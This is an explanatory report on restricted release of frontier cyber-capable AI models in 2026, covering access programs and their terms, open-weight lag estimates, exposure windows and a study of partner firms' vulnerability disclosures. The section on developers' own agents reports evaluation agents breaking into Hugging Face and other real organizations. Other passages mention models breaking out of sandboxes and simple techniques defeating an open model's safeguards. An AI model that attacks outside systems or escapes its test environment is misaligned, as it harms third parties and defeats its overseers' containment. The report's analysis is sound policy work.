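# Restricted frontier AI: who is exposed to its risks, who gets to use it, and on what terms

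## What restricted release is and which programs use it

Restricted release means making an AI model, or one of its capabilities, available only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. The practice became widely known in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited a new model to a few dozen organizations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, developed a similar program around the same time. By December 2026, both companies offered several levels of access, each with its own requirements.

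In that first month, Microsoft was on Anthropic's list, so its engineers could run the model on Microsoft's own code and fix any flaws it found. A hospital with an old version of Windows on its ward computers could not do the same, though it also had a lot to lose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the program, names hospitals among the places where even a small attack can endanger lives.

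Microsoft and the hospital are both exposed parties, meaning that their losses depend on what the capability can do, whether or not they are allowed to use it. Microsoft is also an access holder, an organization or person approved to use the restricted capability. The hospital is an outsider, an exposed party without that approval.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, and an exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about, so no patch for it exists.

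Developers restrict release because the same skill finds flaws for repair and for attack, and they can't easily sell one use without the other. Anthropic's stated aim, as AFP reported in April, was to give defenders time to use the capability before attackers have a comparable one. The company didn't expect that time to be long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

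### The first programs

OpenAI promised a trusted access program before anyone had a model that seemed to need one. The program, announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025), would verify users and give them capabilities withheld from the public. To show the urgency, OpenAI cited a rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't yet decided which capabilities to restrict.

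Anthropic then restricted an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, to such a program. Project Glasswing launched on April 7, 2026 with twelve partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By Anthropic's account, the model had already found thousands of severe zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic had no plans to offer Mythos Preview to the public.

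A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, to the highest tiers of its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI also criticized its rival's method. AFP quoted the company as writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI pointed to the thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams in its program, but this comparison somewhat overstates access to the new model, because those numbers cover everyone in the program and only the top tiers got it.

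On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). The sectors now included healthcare, power, water and communications. But many of the new partners were vendors whose code many other organizations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is far more likely to be true of a company that writes hospital software than of a hospital.

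Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If so, Glasswing, with 200 members, reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

### Public and restricted versions of one model

Withholding a whole model restricts more than its dangerous abilities, and most of what Mythos Preview could do had nothing to do with hacking. On June 9 Anthropic took a narrower approach, offering Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to approved users. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that the two share one base model. They differ in their safeguards. Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two upgrades. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the 5.1 pair on September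 1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on November 9.

In the public version, classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) screen requests for high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research. High-risk cybersecurity work includes writing exploits and penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

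The classifiers also catch legitimate users. At the June launch, Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged that some legitimate security work would be diverted, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic has since recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

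Outside the areas that safeguards restrict, the public model performs almost as well as the restricted one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Within the restricted areas, the public largely lacks permission to use abilities that public models already have. Anthropic also measured how many of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities each model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from a few weeks earlier, in September. This is only one test, run by Anthropic itself.

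OpenAI restricts access differently. On August 10 it split its program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's ordinary models have two layers of protection. A system outside the model screens requests about cybersecurity, and the model itself is trained to refuse certain things. Daybreak Blue removed the external screening for verified defenders but kept the trained refusals. Daybreak Red gave access to separate models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. The first of these under the new scheme was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

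The company measured the difference with an internal set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login. It counted how often each model complied:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, with normal safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue therefore barely helps with requests of this kind. That isn't quite a criticism, because OpenAI designed Blue for work such as malware analysis and checking patches, which the test leaves out. The test also measures only willingness, not skill. Results on skill were mixed in August. The specialist model was better at turning known flaws into working exploits, while the general-purpose model was better at finding flaws and writing them up.

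OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5. According to an OpenAI statement relayed by The Vanguard USA, it outperforms GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship, on most cyber tasks, even where Astra doesn't refuse. Astra had already reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's risk framework, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not make all of its cyber capabilities equally accessible. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating. ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the new model developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All these figures come from OpenAI. If they are accurate, people outside the program now lack access to a model that is more capable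 as well as more compliant.

### Where the programs stand in December 2026

The two companies began with opposite approaches to access, which have since become more similar. Anthropic began with invited partners and now takes applications. On October 6 it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models and the general-purpose Opus and Sonnet models. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks, including exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Glasswing's members are moving to this tier. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program serves biologists.

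OpenAI had objected to choosing defenders centrally, but it now requires an organization to get approval for Daybreak Red and then a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Even Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, according to OpenAI's help page for the program. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can take an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) and remove its refusals. OpenAI also lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models.

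In June OpenAI called Trusted Access for Cyber the "governance model" for Daybreak, but by November it was using both names for the same program. The table therefore treats the earlier Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and the Daybreak tiers as stages of one program.

| Program | Capability withheld from the public | Who may apply | Number of users | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
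| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, April 2026) | All of Mythos Preview; later Mythos 5 | Mostly partners chosen by Anthropic; open-source maintainers could apply | About 50 organizations at first, roughly 200 from June | Members moving to Specialized Access |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, three tiers since October 2026) | Mythos models, and looser cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Individuals and organizations for Defense; organizations only for the other two tiers | Limits per organization: none by default for Defense, 75 people for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | Open to applications |
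| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Advanced biology capabilities of Mythos | Life science researchers | Not known | Open to applications |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI, announced December 2025) | GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the top tiers | Individuals and teams | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026 | Continues as Daybreak |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI, August 2026) | Fewer refusals on some general models, Astra excepted | Individuals, companies and governments | "Thousands" of professionals across Daybreak | Open to applications |
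| Daybreak Red (OpenAI, August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Cyber, fewer refusals on Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Organizations | Within the Daybreak total; "select" customers for GPT-6 Cyber | Open to applications; GPT-6 Cyber access expanding |

The hospital's position has changed since April. If it has a security team, that team can apply for Daybreak Blue or for Defense Access, where Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A hospital on Claude's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security points out that it runs on Mythos 5.2 and doesn't require users to join the verification program. But someone at the hospital has to know these options exist, apply, set them up and deal with what they find. A hospital without such a person still goes without access, even though no rule excludes it.

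### The terms of access

Two organizations with access to the same restricted model may have it on quite different terms. The differences fall into five categories.

Eligibility is the most visible restriction. An independent researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but can't apply for the tiers above them. OpenAI also warns that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee a place in Daybreak.

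A restricted version of a model does not necessarily cost more than an unrestricted one. Anthropic charges the same price per unit of text for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2.

The uses a program permits determine who benefits besides the access holder. Approval for the Cyber Verification Program covers work on an organization's own code and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI does not let access holders extend Daybreak to their customers and refers those who want to do so to a partner program. These limits matter a good deal to small hospitals, which are likely to rely on outside security firms.

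How long access lasts depends on the model as well as the user. GPT-5.5-Cyber will leave OpenAI's API on February 1, 2027, and its users must move to whichever cyber model they have approval for. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organization on Anthropic's developer console adds more people to Red Team or Specialized Access than the tier allows, all its workspaces lose the program's capabilities until the number is back within the limit.

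The notice period, the time between users learning of a change and the change taking effect, gets less attention than the other four. On August 10 OpenAI told individual Daybreak users that they would need hardware security keys from September 1, about three weeks later. Its help page later extended this to October 1 for existing users. Anthropic's Defense Access users face a similar deadline on December 15, when long-lived access keys stop working. Security teams can plan for these dates, but Mythos 5 users seem to have had no such warning in June, when a US government directive suspended the model and Anthropic apologized to its customers for the disruption.

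## How risk and protection reach people without access

Most people and organizations exposed to the risks of a restricted model will never use it. Their safety depends on how others use that model or a similar one. A vendor may use the model to repair software that these people and organizations have installed, and an attacker may later use a similar model to attack software that nobody repaired.

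Some outsiders have even less control than the hospital. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that faster discovery of software flaws also threatens the people whose health records, financial data and location histories are stored in central databases. A patient can't patch the hospital's server, so she depends on the hospital, which depends on its software vendor, and the vendor may or may not have access.

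### When attackers obtain a comparable model

Restricted release gives defenders a head start, the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' use of a comparable one. The head start is clearly over when somebody publishes an open-weight model as good as the restricted one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* why such a release is irreversible. A company can monitor or ban users of a model it runs itself, but it can't do either to people running a downloaded copy.

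AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models, whose parameters are private. It concluded that the open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate combines two kinds of test. In one, the models attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. In the other, the models attacked simulated networks. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for the 32-step attack it describes in most detail. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models when it was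 released, so "four to seven months" understates how far behind V4-Pro is on long attacks. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But the closed models that the open ones matched all dated from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat them.

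In August, Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in cyber capability. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making its own safeguards look better by comparison, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

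On this evidence, Glasswing's first partners had about four months before anyone could download a roughly comparable model. Z.ai released that model less than three months after Anthropic forecast in June that this would take 6 to 12 months.

In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on cyber tasks. Two later estimates of the lag, both for GLM-5.3, disagree. In September NIST put the model around four months behind the leading US systems. A month later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index compiled by the research organization Epoch AI and found a longer lag.

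| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber evaluations | 4 months |
| NIST, September 2026, as reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber evaluations | About 4 months |
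| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The answer depends on the test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits for 41 past flaws in the Chrome browser. Irregular also found a large gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of 10 in a different assessment.

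An attacker who waits also pays less. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Meanwhile the closed models have improved, so the next capability to reach attackers will be stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

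The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network to respond to an attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization, but he thought the models' progress changed the risk for every organization. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a comparable one would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and a jump of this size may take longer to copy.

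### When the restricted model itself gets out

Attackers who can get into a restricted model don't have to wait for a comparable one. At least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The developer still runs the model then, and can shut intruders out once it notices them. If thieves copied the model's parameters, the developer would lose that control, as it does with an open-weight release.

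Each additional access holder gives intruders another possible way in, which is an argument for keeping the list short. But this group got in through a vendor, and a shorter list of partners would not have stopped it.

Rivals can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Just Security says distillation is part of the reason Chinese companies have caught up with American ones so quickly, and expects restricted access to slow the process without stopping it. If so, tighter restrictions can give everyone, including people without access, more time before rivals catch up.

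### When patches give flaws away

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack people who haven't installed it. For years, organizations have taken weeks or months to install new patches. Just Security calls that delay untenable when AI can exploit a flaw within minutes or hours of its discovery.

Installing updates promptly doesn't always protect users. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in the open, and a fix can appear in the public code before the update that contains it reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report by Epoch AI researchers that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user who installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been exposed. Only Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

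Restricted release gives attackers more patches to study. Mozilla's team used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 in Firefox 148 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Each of the 271 fixes makes people who have installed it safer, but studying it may help attackers target people who haven't.

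### When a developer's own agents reach third parties

In the summer of 2026, AI developers themselves became a source of harm to outsiders. During tests of hacking skills, their agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organizations' systems.

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. OpenAI's agents attacked it from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, so it could not have told Hugging Face who the attacker was until a week after the attack ended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test took part.

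Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. An affected organization that relied on the public announcement would have learned of the earliest problems at least three months late.

Restricting who may use a model does little about this kind of harm. The three Anthropic models were Opus 4.7, which was on general sale; Mythos 5, which was restricted; and an internal model. Giving defenders a head start over criminals doesn't help either, because the developer's agents have the newest capability before any outside defender does. Containment during tests and quick notification would help. Compensating the victims is a separate matter.

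### How protection reaches outsiders

These programs protect outsiders mostly through products they already use, with no action needed on their part. Someone who has never heard of Glasswing receives Mozilla's fixes with the next Firefox update. Cloud services can spread protection even more easily, because the provider repairs its own servers and the customer has nothing to install. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has tested Mythos on live code in critical parts of its infrastructure.

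This kind of protection can reach people without access. A bank in an excluded country still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned in June that most of the world had no access to the new models and might come to depend on US firms for its security. Just Security similarly argues that organizations in China and Russia will stay vulnerable unless they buy more software and services from the companies in the American programs.

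Protection reaches people less reliably through installed software. In 2017 a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, hit more than 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England. Chatham House notes that the damage was accidental. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm used about two months earlier, but the patch protected only the machines on which someone had installed it.

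Old software may have no patch. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities among the organizations that can't afford to replace it. If the vendor has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, someone who finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to.

Microsoft's engineers have good reason to search Windows for flaws because their customers run it, but they have no reason to search an appointment system that a hospital built for itself. The hospital has to find somebody with access who will do the work. Anthropic's separate approvals for security firms that serve clients therefore affect organizations without access that run custom software more than customers of large vendors.

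Just Security expects many organizations to move to cloud services run by companies with early access. This would give them protection they can't provide for themselves. It would also concentrate responsibility in a few large companies, so one company's mistake could affect all its customers at once.

Outsiders can also get protection from open-weight models, which they can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic has the better argument about hospitals. Hugging Face has engineers who can use a downloaded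 model during an attack. Outsiders without such engineers gain little from the model, far less than any attacker who can run it.

### Calculating an exposure window

A simple calculation shows how the head start and the speed of repair combine. Count the months from defenders' first use of a capability, and suppose that attackers can exploit any remaining flaw as soon as the head start ends. Then:

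**Exposure in months = months until the party's flaws are fixed − head start in months, and never less than zero.**

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose the head start is six months. A partner with access fixes its flaws in month 3. A customer of a large vendor is slow to install patches and finishes in month 8, while an outsider with custom software finishes in month 16.

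If the developer restricts access more tightly, attackers take longer to catch up, and the head start grows to nine months. But the security firm that would have examined the outsider's software loses its access, so the outsider's repairs are delayed until month 22.

| Party | Fixed in month | Exposure with a 6-month head start | Fixed in month, tighter restriction | Exposure with a 9-month head start |
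|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Partner | 3 | 0 months | 3 | 0 months |
| Slow-patching customer | 8 | 2 months | 8 | 0 months |
| Outsider with bespoke software | 16 | 10 months | 22 | 13 months |

The tighter restriction helps the customer and harms the outsider, and the partner is safe either way. The outsider is worse off because its repairs are delayed by six months while the head start grows by only three. If its repairs had been delayed by three months, to month 19, its exposure would have stayed at 10 months. In general, a party still exposed when the head start ends benefits from a tighter restriction only if the restriction delays attackers more than it delays that party's repairs.

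The change shortens each such customer's exposure by two months and lengthens each such outsider's by three. If every month counts equally, total exposure falls only when there are more than 1.5 such customers for every such outsider, and nobody knows the real ratio.

Defenders of wider access have made the corresponding argument about actual policy. When the US government's June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives objected in an open letter. According to Stokel-Walker, they argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before hackers exploit them. In the calculation's terms, they expected repairs to be delayed. Their argument does not establish how long that delay would be or how much longer attackers would have to wait.

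AISI's range of lags shows roughly how much the head start matters. With a four-month head start and the original repair dates, the customer is exposed for four months and the outsider for 12. With a seven-month head start, the customer is exposed for one month and the outsider for nine. The extra three months remove most of the customer's exposure but only a quarter of the outsider's. Faster repair would reduce the outsider's exposure more than any plausible extension of the head start.

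Published patches can leave the customer exposed for longer than the table shows. Suppose the partner is also the customer's software vendor and publishes its patches in month 3. If attackers can turn those patches into exploits immediately, as Epoch's experiment suggests they sometimes can, the customer is exposed from month 3 to month 8, which is five months instead of two. Extending the general head start to nine months doesn't shorten this exposure. For flaws like these, the customer has to install patches faster.

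This gives attackers a period of opportunity, though many exposed parties will get through it unharmed. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. But building a working exploit used to require scarce experts, and the same article argues that models that build exploits autonomously could let many more governments and criminal groups carry out such attacks.

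### Why biology is different

Developers also restrict their models' biology capabilities over similar concerns about misuse. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended biology and chemistry questions, and that models were getting better at helping people in the laboratory in real time.

Restricted release protects outsiders from hacking partly because a discovery that helps an attacker can also help a vendor write a patch. Just Security calls the approach "uniquely effective" for cyber risks for this reason and suggests that other risks may need a different response. If an approved biologist uses a model to identify a dangerous property of a virus, no vendor can issue a patch. Somebody has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment and get it to each person.

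Even a fast response can take longer than the head start defenders get. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and no regulator authorized a fully tested vaccine until December. If a response took that long and defenders had a six-month head start, there would still be at least five months of exposure before most people could get a dose. The COVID-19 researchers also knew which virus they were fighting, while defenders preparing for an attack that hasn't happened would have to guess.

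Some biological protection reaches people who took no part in producing it. Vaccination can protect the unvaccinated by slowing the spread of a disease, and companies that make DNA to order can help protect the public by screening for dangerous sequences. But these measures take deliberate work by health services and manufacturers. Giving a few more biologists access to a model doesn't spread protection the way giving Mozilla access does.

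A head start is therefore worth less in biology unless somebody uses it to build those defenses, and the case for restriction depends more on keeping the capability away from attackers for a long time. It is unclear how long developers could do that. AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months applies only to cyber capabilities.

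## Measured effects on firms with and without access

Researchers can measure some of these effects in software, because vendors publish many of the flaws they fix. Each published flaw normally gets a number in an international list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with a date, the affected products and often the name of whoever found it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a 2026 working paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, uses these records to study the first six months of Project Glasswing. It compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that Anthropic barred from it. It also tracks the independent researchers who used to find flaws in the partners' software, and the attackers who exploit such flaws.

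### How the comparison works

The 13 firms in the group with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May 2026. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to Chinese-controlled companies, so none of them could join Glasswing.

The Chinese firms could use domestic AI models, although these were weaker. On ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The comparison between firms with and without access therefore measures what a restricted American model adds to the tools that excluded firms already had.

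Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares how fast two groups grow, because a simple before-and-after count would mix the effect of Mythos with the effects of anything else that changed in April 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner goes from 20 published flaws a month to 60, while a comparison firm goes from 4 to 6. The partner's count tripled and the other firm's grew by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). This estimate is right only if the partner's count would also have grown by half without access, which nobody can observe.

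The actual calculation covers 280 firms over 12 months, October 2025 to September 2026. In words, the equation is:

**log(1 + flaws published) = the firm's usual level + the general level that month + the effect of access + an unexplained remainder**

The firm's usual level accounts for differences such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker, and the monthly level accounts for changes that affect every firm. The effect of access applies only to the 13 firms, from the month each one got the model. Taking the logarithm turns the effect into a proportion, and adding one keeps months with no published flaws in the calculation.

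### What changed at the firms with access

Access raised the publication of flaws by an estimated 0.784 log points, or about 120%. The average before the launch was 29 flaws per firm per month, so this is an increase of about 36.

The additional flaws included serious ones. The number of high-impact flaws, which could do more than the median amount of damage, rose about two and a half times, and the number that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. AI finds memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms them, but the partners also published about twice as many flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

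The firms do not seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, which would have meant publishing more flaws that had waited a long time. The number published more than 90 days after getting a CVE number barely changed, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22.

The sharpest change was in what the firms' own staff found:

| Who found the flaw | Flaws per firm and month before access | After access |
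|---|---:|---:|
| The firm's own staff | 4 | 32 |
| Outside people and organizations | 18 | 54 |
| Not recorded | 7 | 30 |
| All | 29 | 116 |

These raw averages quadrupled, a much larger increase than the estimated 120%. The main reason is that the equation gives every firm equal weight, and the largest vendors' counts rose the most. Google published an average of 70 flaws a month before the launch and 671 a month from June to September. Microsoft's average rose from 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation published about nine a month in both periods.

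JPMorganChase, a bank and one of the 13 firms, published no CVEs in the whole period. Any vulnerabilities its engineers found in its own systems never reached the CVE list, so we can't tell from CVE counts whether access made the bank safer.

### How far to trust the estimate

With only 13 firms, standard statistical methods can make results look more certain than they are. Mosk therefore also estimated the effect for each firm separately and tested the average. If access had no effect, an average this far from zero would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. Leaving out any one firm gives an estimate between 0.69 and 0.87, so no single firm accounts for the result.

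He also ran the calculation on an imaginary launch in April 2025, a year too early, and found nothing. That makes it less likely that the two groups were already drifting apart. But the size of the estimate depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Effect in log points | Rise in published flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
| All Chinese firms | 0.784 | About 120% |
| The 27 best-known Chinese technology firms only | – | About 90% |
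| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | About 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 0.339 | About 40% |
| All Chinese firms, imaginary launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | None detectable |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the general public in February 2026, but not to Chinese firms. When Mosk allows the gap to widen from February as well as from April, the February increase is 0.452 log points, nearly as large as the one he attributes to Mythos Preview. This suggests that much of the advantage came from a model that almost any American firm could buy. However, some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the February increase includes part of its effect.

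OpenAI's models raise a similar difficulty, because the paper does not separate out their effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing began, and Chinese firms couldn't use that model either. If Glasswing's partners used it, some of their extra discoveries came from OpenAI's model.

The 26 large non-Chinese firms, which include Oracle, Intel and several American banks, are a fairer comparison in this respect because they could buy the same public models. The estimate falls to 40% against them and is only weakly significant by the usual test. Mosk had to end this comparison in May, after only two months, because Anthropic expanded the program on June 2 without naming the new members. The shorter period accounts for part of the drop, since the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months than it later became.

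Some of the 26 comparison firms may also have had the model from the start. At the launch, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organizations that it didn't name. In a May 22 progress report, Anthropic said that Oracle and two Glasswing partners were finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but it didn't say which model Oracle used. If any comparison firm had Mythos Preview, the estimate is too low.

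The two main figures measure different effects. The 120% is closer to the value over six months of having access to all American frontier AI rather than none. The 40% is closer to what the restricted model added, in its first two months, for companies that could already buy other good models. The 40% is the relevant figure for a European software company outside the program, but it is much less certain.

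China's disclosure rules are another possible source of error. Since 2021 Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has limited what they may tell organizations abroad. The comparison measures only changes, so rules that stayed constant would not bias it. But if China tightened them in April 2026, the partners' growth would look larger than it was.

Mosk looked for signs that flaws in Chinese products were being withheld from the public and found none. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 flaws per month in their own products, up from 46. The share published through independent organizations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, hardly changed. More independent researchers were credited with finding flaws in Chinese products. He concedes that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

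A harder problem is that Anthropic chose the firms. It picked some of the world's largest software producers, whose security teams could act on what the model found. Their results are weak evidence of how much the same model would help a small vendor or a hospital with two IT staff.

### The rise beyond the partners

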